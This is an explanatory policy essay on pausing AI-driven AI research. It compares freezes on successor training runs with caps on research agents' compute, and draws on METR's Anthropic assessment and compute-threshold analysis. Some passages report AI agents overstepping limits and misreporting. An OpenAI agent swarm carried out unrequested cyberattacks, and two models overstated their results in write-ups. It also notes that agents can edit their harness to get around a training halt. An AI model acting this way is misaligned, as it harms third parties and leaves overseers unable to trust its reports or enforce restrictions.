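# Halting successor training runs or limiting compute for AI research agents: two ways to pause AI-driven AI research

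## The two freezes and the research loop they act on

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their most capable AI models in generations. Each generation comes from a training run, a very large computation that adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Until a few years ago, people did all the work around these runs, including thinking of improvements, writing the code, testing it and judging the results. AI models now do a growing share of this work. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on its own practice, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. When models help build better models, which then help more, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

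A government or company that wants to pause AI-driven AI research can intervene at two points. A training freeze halts large training runs for successor models, meaning models that their developer intends to be more capable than its current best. An agent compute cap allows training to continue but limits the computing power ("compute") that existing models may use when they work as researchers. Each rule leaves much of the research loop running.

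### The loop in five steps

1. A developer runs many copies of its best trained model as research agents. Each copy gets a goal, some tools and access to code, and then works with little step-by-step direction: it acts, looks at the result and acts again. Agents can also hand hours of work to other agents.
2. The agents propose changes to the way the developer builds models, and write the code to test them. A change might be a better filter for the training data, a faster routine for the chips or a new way of scoring a model's answers.
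3. The experiments run on compute of their own, separate from the chips that run the agents. Most ideas fail here.
4. The developer puts the findings that held up into a large training run. This starts with pretraining, the biggest stage, in which the model learns from a broad mass of data. Post-training follows, and shapes the model for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning (the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well).
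5. The finished successor replaces the old model as research agent, and the developer starts again at the top with a better researcher.

People are still involved in every one of these steps. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to work on. In an April 2026 project, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined working time and for about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, and coded and tested their ideas almost unaided. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules,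 and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of production scale, where a successor training run would have to use it.

The research loop still includes people. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that a human still audits the outcomes in nearly all of them. They add that the most advanced practice takes place inside the large developers, and outsiders learn of it only through what those companies choose to publish.

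### Three uses of compute, and one task that passes through them

The two freezes restrict different uses of the same chips. A routine task in Anthropic's model testing involves all of these uses. With each new release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed up the code as much as possible without breaking it. A fixed set of tests checks for errors.

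Claude reads the code, finds which parts take the most time and writes a new version. All of this uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a model after training. The amount used grows with the number of agents and how long each one works.

Next, the new version has to run. The chips train the small model, a timer measures how long that takes, and the checks confirm that the output is still right. The compute used for these trials is called experiment compute. The amount depends on the trials' size and number, and would be the same if a human had written the code. Claude builds on the new version if it is faster and tries something else if it isn't.

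Engineers could then use such a trick in the training code for a successor. That code runs on training compute, and the trick would let the same chips do more training in the same number of weeks. This last step is hypothetical. Anthropic warns against treating the speed-ups in its test as speed-ups of real training runs.

These uses overlap, because an experiment is very often a small training run. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a miniature research program called autoresearch. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes how an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the new version for five minutes, and keeps or discards the change depending on the score. It repeats this all night on a single chip. Nobody would call a model from one of these five-minute runs a successor, so a training freeze needs a compute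 threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which the rule applies.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because the model's many attempts during training are themselves inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify these attempts as internal inference, alongside a company's coding agents. Anyone drafting a cap on agent compute has to decide whether to count them, since doing so would restrict post-training as well as research.

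*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the run that produces a named model as the last step of a long exploration. Before that run, companies use compute for experiments at various scales, for synthetic data (training material that models generate) and for models that they never release. The new evidence followed the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI, which published the work, had earlier reached a similar estimate for OpenAI. According to a note in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments. If the pattern still holds, a freeze on the final run alone leaves most of a developer's research compute free.

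### Where each freeze cuts

A training freeze stops the fourth step. The agents and experiments keep running, but no large training run uses the findings, and no successor takes over the research. These unused findings form an overhang, a stock of progress that a developer can use quickly once the restriction ends. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers this overhang the main weakness of rules that only delay training runs. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects sudden bursts of progress when regulators approve the runs, and worries that in the meantime China could steal the accumulated methods or that they could spread to others.

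An agent compute cap limits the first step. Fewer agents work, or they work for fewer hours, so fewer ideas get tested. Human researchers still work as before, and the experiments they design continue. The developer may still start a large training run with the findings it already has and, unless the rule forbids it, may use the chips freed from the agents for that run. If a more capable successor comes out, it will probably get more research done per unit of compute than its predecessor, so a fixed compute cap will allow more research with each generation.

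Despite its similar name, the cap that Dean and Larsen propose is much broader than an agent compute cap. It covers all the compute used to make models more capable, including experiments, data generation and training, as well as the agents that support them. Others would restrict the age or capability of the models that do the research, for instance by requiring a waiting period before a new model may take part. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find the broad cap about as good as such restrictions or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed.

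### The shorter loop

Research agents can also improve without new pretraining. A developer can lightly adjust its existing model or improve the system around it, and get a better or cheaper researcher within the same generation. In this shorter loop, the agents run experiments, and the results are used directly to improve the agents.

An agent can get around a halt on training by changing its harness, the software that turns a bare model into an agent. Chen and colleagues list standing instructions, tool definitions, memory, libraries of saved skills and stopping rules among the harness's parts. These are all ordinary text and code, so an agent can edit them. The changes accumulate from one task to the next while the weights stay the same. The survey also cites earlier work in which using extra computation at run time to revise answers and search among them sometimes improved results more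 than using a larger model.

Agents can also help improve an existing model through post-training. They write practice problems, attempt them and build the graders that score the attempts, and the developer uses all this to update the model's weights. Whether a training freeze covers such an update depends on its threshold and on whether post-training counts towards it.

If agents improve inference efficiency so that the same model runs on half the chips, the developer can run twice as many agents on its existing hardware without any training. An agent compute cap leaves this gain in place too, since twice as many agents fit under the same limit.

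It is not settled how far the shorter loop can go without a new base model. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard and eventually levels off, from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the standard. Nearly everything in their survey is bounded. Self-training works where a machine can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. This limits the shorter loop, but less than it first appears, because a good part of AI engineering can be checked by running tests or measuring a program's speed. A training freeze would leave that work untouched, whereas an agent compute cap would at least reduce the number of agents doing it.

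### Why the choice is live in late 2026

For years, the usual objection to such proposals was that no company would slow down while its rivals kept going. The leading developers still make that argument, but since June 2026 they have begun to treat the competitive pressure as a problem to solve.

In its report of 4 June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (work on the most capable models), and that it expected to use that option itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company alone would achieve much less, because it would mainly change who is in front. A credible pause would also need agreed terms for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*,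 that this was not a genuine call to slow down and that a slowdown was impossible anyway. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing days before the report.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day 1,134 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later there were 1,224 signatories, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, which reprints the text. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they left open what the tools should be. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive,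 Sam Altman, told reporters that week that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In January, he had still considered one fundamentally impossible because autocracies would press on regardless, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei now gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that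 of an employee, and called for limits on the rate of progress, first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race is dangerous but objected to the call coming from Amodei, because Anthropic was winning that race and the industry should not police itself.

### Pause and pacing

The letter used the word "pacing", and thezvi credits its success partly to avoiding "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", which let people sign who would not have backed a halt. But writers use "pacing" in two ways. For Amodei, it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level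 appear. Under their definition, a temporary pause is one way of pacing, and they list it as the first of four options, a stopgap until better rules are ready.

The disagreement is about policy as well as wording. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The next day, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

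The broader definition suits the two freezes better, because a rule can stop one activity completely and still only delay the capability it targets. A training freeze fully pauses successor training, but the agents can keep improving through the shorter loop. An agent compute cap of zero would pause all research by AI agents but leave human researchers free to train a successor. A higher cap would only slow the rate at which agents produce new findings.

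## Finding which input drives the speed-up

A pause slows AI-driven research only if it restricts an input the research depends on. The two most important inputs are experiment compute and research labour, meaning the work of the people and agents who think of changes and code them. An agent compute cap reduces research labour, whereas a training freeze restricts neither input directly. Anyone choosing between the two rules would therefore want to know how much of the recent speed-up came from agents and how much from extra chips.

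### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

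METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR limits the conclusion to well-specified tasks and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

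The estimate depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. But when METR includes models from other developers, the figure falls to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

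METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.) METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

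The public can examine some of the evidence that Anthropic sped up, but has to rely on METR for the cause. The cause matters more for choosing which kind of freeze to use.

### A formula for labour and compute

Ryan Greenblatt's formula, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, gives a rough way to compare the two inputs:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

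Progress here means how fast a developer finds better methods, and compute means experiment compute. Both inputs are set to 1 at their starting level. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling only one helps less, because extra researchers run short of chips to test their ideas, and extra chips are of little use without ideas worth testing. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function.

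If a rule halves research labour and nothing else changes, the developer's algorithmic progress slows to 0.5^0.55, or 0.68, of its previous pace. Halving experiment compute instead gives 0.5^0.45, or 0.73, and halving both gives 0.50. On these numbers the two inputs matter about equally, and halving either one slows progress by only about 30%.

The exponents are a judgment. Greenblatt also finds both 0.7 for labour with 0.3 for compute and the reverse somewhat plausible. With 0.7 for labour, halving labour reduces the pace to 0.62 times its original level, while halving compute reduces it only to 0.81. Swapping the exponents swaps these results, so a regulator cannot determine from the formula alone which input is better to cut. The formula also describes the pace at a single moment and ignores that ideas get harder to find. Greenblatt trusts it for increases of up to about thirty times.

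In this formula, Greenblatt measures labour as serial speed-up, which is how much faster every employee would have to do everything without AI, including thinking and meetings, to match what they achieve with AI now. A team working four times as fast achieves much more than a team four times as large, because a larger team duplicates work and struggles to divide it up. A company can truthfully report speed, equivalent staff or the share of code that AI writes as its "productivity gain", and each implies a very different pace of research.

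In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. If that meant a fourfold serial speed-up, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt doubted that the serial speed-up was that large and estimated it at about 1.55 times, which would make algorithmic progress only 1.27 times as fast.

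### From faster research to more capable models

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to growth in training compute. On that split, a fourfold serial speed-up makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, because only the algorithmic part accelerates. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times if experiment compute is unchanged.

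Cotra reaches a higher figure by a similar route. If overall progress has doubled, algorithmic progress must have risen by a factor of two or three. Cotra gives labour and compute roughly equal weight, so the labour speed-up must be the square of that factor, between four and nine. It must now be higher still, perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, and the human workforce has not grown any faster to compensate. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

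The match between ten and twelve is weak support. Self-reported gains are ambiguous in the way Greenblatt complained about, and the required speed-up depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is used. If we start from the central estimate of 1.9 and credit 80% of the acceleration to AI, Greenblatt's formula gives a required labour speed-up of about 3.8, ignoring the loss of easy ideas. If we start from 1.4, it gives only about 2.

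All of these calculations assume that experiment compute stayed on its old trend, and it may not have.

### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If agents help produce three times as many ideas worth testing, the obvious response is to run three times as many experiments. Tadepalli therefore assumes that Anthropic increased its R&D compute, the chips that run these experiments, in proportion to the gain from AI.

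That assumption changes the attribution. If AI multiplies labour by K and compute grows by the same factor, progress rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Labour accounts for 55% of this rise and compute for 45% (measured in logarithms, so that the parts add up). Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra chips. With compute growing in step, overall progress also doubles once AI makes researchers 2.5 times as fast, instead of 5.3.

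METR's confidence about training compute does not address this objection, because a company can keep its large training runs growing as before and still give far more chips to experiments.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from an incentive. Anthropic's chips are limited, so running more experiments means buying hardware or taking it from customers and training runs. If experiment compute grew beyond its old trend by only the square root of the gain from AI, AI's share would be about 57%. If it didn't grow beyond that trend, AI's share would remain 80%.

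Part of the disagreement may also come from two meanings of "due to AI". If labour and experiment compute both rose by a factor of 2.5, and algorithmic progress with them, removing the agents but keeping the extra chips would slow progress from 2.5 to about 1.5 times the original rate, while removing the chips but keeping the agents would slow it to about 1.7 times. But perhaps Anthropic only moved those chips to research because the agents gave it so much to test. Without agents it would then use the chips elsewhere, and progress would return to its original rate. In that sense AI caused the whole acceleration, even though the chips supplied nearly half of it, and METR and Tadepalli could both be right. A regulator needs the breakdown by input because a cap on agents does not require a company to give up the extra chips.

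Anthropic's own safety rules already depend on what caused a speed-up. As Cotra describes them, they set a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, overall progress must run, or be about to run, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must plausibly explain this, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A law that copied the rules' wording would lead to the same dispute, since a company could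 attribute its speed-up to extra chips rather than AI.

### Where the idle chips go

Both freezes leave chips idle, and a developer can move those chips to experiments. This weakens both freezes, and Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much.

In an illustrative research pool of 100 units of compute, a successor training run uses 30 and experiments use 70. A training freeze idles the 30 units. If the developer moves them all to experiments, experiment compute rises from 70 to 100 units, and algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of (100/70)^0.45, or about 17%. Greenblatt's alternative exponents give speed-ups from 11% to 28%. The extra findings cannot go into a successor during the freeze, so they add to the overhang. This side effect disappears if the developer uses the chips to serve customers instead.

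But a freeze also prevents better models from making research labour more productive. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One small engineering task cannot establish that this gain holds across all research work, but if it did, algorithmic progress would rise by 38%, more than twice the gain from the idle chips. A freeze long enough to prevent such a step between models therefore probably slows research on balance, though a short one may speed it up.

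Suppose the agents' own inference takes 20 units on top of the 100. An agent compute cap that halves it frees 10 units, and experiments grow from 70 to 80. This alone raises the pace by about 6%. If research labour also halves, the pace falls to 0.73 of its old level, compared with 0.68 without the extra experiments, so they make up for only a small part of the loss.

But halving the agents' compute would not necessarily halve research labour. The human researchers would keep working, and the developer would presumably drop the agents' least useful tasks first. Running fewer agents is also more like cutting staff than slowing everyone down, and by Greenblatt's reasoning, cutting staff slows research less. If labour fell by only a tenth, the freed chips would make up for the whole loss. A well-run developer would already have moved the chips if that were so, which means labour would probably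 fall by more than a tenth, but 0.73 is still too optimistic a forecast for a cap of this size.

A complete ban on research agents would have a much bigger effect. If agents make labour four times as fast, losing them cuts algorithmic progress to 0.47 of its pace, or 0.52 once all 20 units go to experiments. Dean and Larsen's broader cap instead limits total compute, so a developer may still move chips between uses but cannot make up for the cut that way.

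### When labour and compute are poor substitutes

In Greenblatt's formula, more labour can make up for scarce chips without limit. This may overstate how well labour can replace chips, since a thousand agents with no chips to run their tests on would achieve little, however good their ideas.

Economists handle such cases with a more general function, in which a number called the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. At 1 it gives Greenblatt's formula. At 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb–Douglas than to strong complementarity, but is unsure. An elasticity of 0.5 makes a useful test, because the function becomes simple:

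algorithmic progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

The inputs again start at 1, and small changes have the same effect as before, but large changes do not. If compute stays at 1, progress can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2, however much labour the agents add. The agents could then make overall progress at most about 1.8 times as fast. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just above that limit, though its interval extends well below it. For AI to account for even the supposed 80% of the acceleration, labour would have to speed up by a factor of about 18, which is more than Anthropic's staff have reported. If labour and compute are such poor substitutes, extra experiment compute very likely contributed to the acceleration, as Tadepalli claims.

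The table applies both functions to the changes discussed above. Each number is the new pace of algorithmic progress as a multiple of the pace just before the change. The last column assumes that agents have already made labour four times as fast while experiment compute stayed constant.

| Change | Greenblatt's formula | Poor substitutes, at the starting point | Poor substitutes, after labour has quadrupled |
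|---|---|---|---|
| Halve research labour | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Halve research labour, move 10 freed units to experiments | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Halve experiment compute | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Halve both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Move an idle training run's 30 units to experiments | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.30 |

The choice of function hardly matters at the starting point, but it matters a great deal once agents have made labour plentiful, because chips become the scarce input. Halving labour then reduces the developer's pace by only 19%, or 12% if it can use the freed chips. The side effect of a training freeze nearly doubles, from 17% to 30%. Both freezes become less effective at slowing research, and a limit on experiment compute, which neither freeze includes, becomes the most effective of the three.

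If experiment compute had instead kept up with labour, as Tadepalli assumes, the two inputs would be back in balance and the middle column would apply. The same missing data would therefore settle the disputes over how much of the acceleration came from chips and how well a cap on agents would work today.

### Whether experiments have to grow

The larger a useful experiment has to be, the scarcer experiment compute becomes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as one of several frictions that could slow a loop of self-improving research. The limited data suggest that if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, better software alone could not set off runaway progress. Each advance would increase the compute needed to test the next one, so developers with a fixed number of chips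 could run fewer tests.

It is unclear whether experiments need to grow this way. Researchers may learn little from small trials about what works in a run thousands of times larger. But they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and might get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data.

The answer affects how much a training freeze would slow research. If small tests suffice, research could continue under almost any compute threshold. If only large tests are informative, a low threshold would forbid many of them, so the freeze would slow research as well as the use of its results in a successor.

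Even without the redactions, METR's finding of no bottlenecks would not resolve this either. A company that can keep adding chips may never run into a compute bottleneck, but a legal limit on those chips could create one.

The same paper reviews how fast ideas get harder to find, using a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI did all the research and *r* were above 1, each improvement would add enough research labour to make the next one come sooner. If *r* were below 1, progress would slow. Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, estimate from historical data on three subfields of AI that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

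That result might not hold if experiment compute is fixed. Suppose that *r* describes the return to labour and compute together, and that only labour grows. Greenblatt's formula then reduces the loop to 0.55 of its strength, which lowers the range to between 0.66 and 1.05. Progress would fade in most of that range. Limiting experiment compute might therefore stop the loop from sustaining itself while the agents keep working, which is a strong reason to care about experiment compute even if agents caused most of the acceleration so far.

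Some evidence suggests this conclusion is too simple. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson and colleagues that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off runaway progress, even if AI cannot do some tasks. But hardware takes years to design, build and install, so this finding matters less for a pause of a few months.

### What the agents contribute

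The formula treats labour as one quantity, although inventing a method and implementing it are different kinds of work. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent one, asking them to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are poor evidence that they can invent one.

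In METR's pilot, people using Fable 5 were also 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. Both results make sense if agents mostly help carry out research faster, while people still supply many of the important ideas. METR's participants chose their approach together with the model and could immediately measure whether the script ran faster. In Epoch AI's test, nobody was there to correct a model that picked a poor direction.

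This is evidence against treating agents as an independent source of progress, at least for the models tested. It is consistent with METR's 80%, because a model that cannot invent a training method can still save its users most of their working week. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They add that in some settings AI systems already outperform human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

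An agent compute cap would therefore mainly reduce implementation, debugging and the number of variants a team can try. People would have to do more of that work themselves, leaving less time for ideas. The best human ideas would still get tested, but more slowly. As agents take over the choice of what to test, the same cap would slow research more, because the remaining people could no longer make up for the lost work.

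### Measurements that would help

A regulator could require companies to report the missing numbers. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate the returns to research, policymakers need to know how companies divide their R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Figures covering several years would be the most useful, because they would show whether experiment compute grew along with the agents.

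Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, one of which is the allocation of compute. The company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A single week cannot show a trend. "AI-driven research" also needs a precise definition before anyone bases a cap on it, since it could cover the compute used to run the agents, the compute used by experiments the agents start, or both.

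An experiment would give more direct evidence than any of these accounts. METR's pilot randomly assigned people different models. A developer could randomly assign teams different amounts of compute instead, halving the compute for running agents on some teams and the compute for experiments on others. A few weeks later, it could compare how many of each group's findings hold up at larger scale. The results would replace Greenblatt's guessed exponents with measured ones, at least for that developer's current models.

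## Writing a freeze on successor training runs

A law that freezes successor training must define which runs it forbids. Whether a model is a successor depends on its developer's intention, which an inspector cannot measure. The drafter therefore needs a numerical threshold, which could be based on the amount of computation in the run, the model's test scores, or how well the model predicts text.

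### A line in FLOP

The usual unit of training run size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Its big advantage is that a developer can calculate a run's size before starting it, from the number of chips and the planned number of days.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25. The ban would therefore rule out training GPT-4 again by the same methods.

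Existing laws set higher thresholds, and crossing them triggers duties rather than a ban. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

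A thousand good data-centre chips from 2023 would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. Each chip does roughly 4×10^14 useful operations per second in training, so a thousand do 4×10^17 per second and finish in 2.5 million seconds.

| Line | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 29 days |

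A developer with 100,000 chips would exceed MIRI's limit within a working day, so a rule with that limit has to require developers to declare their runs in advance.

The law also needs to define "useful." The same chip could in theory do about 10^15 operations per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If the law counts the operations the chips could have done, which is easier to check, the thousand chips reach 10^24 in under 12 days. The law can count either actual or theoretical operations, as long as it specifies which.

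The harder problem is that frontier models may fall below the legal compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in early December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. A freeze that used the threshold in Californian law would have allowed most of them. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argued that a developer that put no limits on its research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Compute would still matter enormously, but the developer would use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

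### How a fixed line loosens

Training methods improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a better model every year. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every *h* months, then a run of C FLOP started *t* months after the law takes effect will reach the performance that would have required C × 2^(t/h) FLOP when the law took effect.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that *h* had been about eight months over the preceding decade, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. It may be much shorter now. Under Greenblatt's split between algorithms and compute, doubling the pace of overall progress means algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which would reduce *h* to 3.2 months. The table shows how much compute a run at the original level of skill would need to match a run of 10^24 FLOP.

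| Months after the law takes effect | *h* = 8 months | *h* = 3.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7×10^24 | 3.7×10^24 |
| 12 | 2.8×10^24 | 1.3×10^25 |
| 24 | 8×10^24 | 1.8×10^26 |

If training methods keep improving at the historical rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of today's best models would keep runs below it from matching those models for 27 months, or about 11 at the faster rate. Both figures assume that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. Some methods may help only large runs, in which case a low threshold would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests.

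A drafter can write the decline into the law, so that the limit halves every *h* months. If *h* is eight, a limit of 10^24 FLOP becomes 3.5×10^23 after a year and 1.3×10^23 after two. But a falling limit eventually forbids experiments and small commercial models that nobody meant to stop. The regulator also doesn't know *h*. Developers could reveal it by reporting the FLOP used and the prediction quality reached in each large run, because together these show how much compute a given quality now takes.

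The drift is tolerable for a freeze of a few months if the threshold starts well below the frontier, but a fixed threshold would be close to useless over several years.

### Inference scaling

Better training methods take effect during training, so a lower training threshold could catch them. But a developer can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer, letting it make many attempts and keeping the best. A training threshold does not count the compute this uses.

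A research task uses far less compute than a training run. A model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights it uses to process each token, which is a word or word fragment) does about 2×10^11 FLOP per token. A long research task of ten million tokens then takes 2×10^18 FLOP, and a hundred attempts at it take 2×10^20, which is 0.02% of MIRI's limit. Even if a law counted this compute task by task, each task would fall far below the limit, though thousands of agents working all year would use a great deal in total.

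It is hard to say how much of recent progress came this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up around the same time that developers, within a few months, scaled up inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning before answering. Progress sped up on three of the four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such constrained conditions, so the result cannot separate the effect of extra running time from that of training models to use it.

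A training threshold, however it is worded, can't cover running existing agents for longer, because that involves no training. A limit on the agents' own compute would cover it. But a developer may also train on what the longer runs produce, and a training freeze can count that.

### What counts as one run

If a law forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP without defining a run, a developer can train a model in two runs of 9×10^23 FLOP each. The simplest remedy is to keep a running total for each set of weights. This total includes the total for the weights it started from, all the FLOP spent on changing them since, and the FLOP spent on generating its training data.

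Existing law already supplies most of the definition of a training run that a freeze would need. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A recital of the EU AI Act also includes synthetic data generation.

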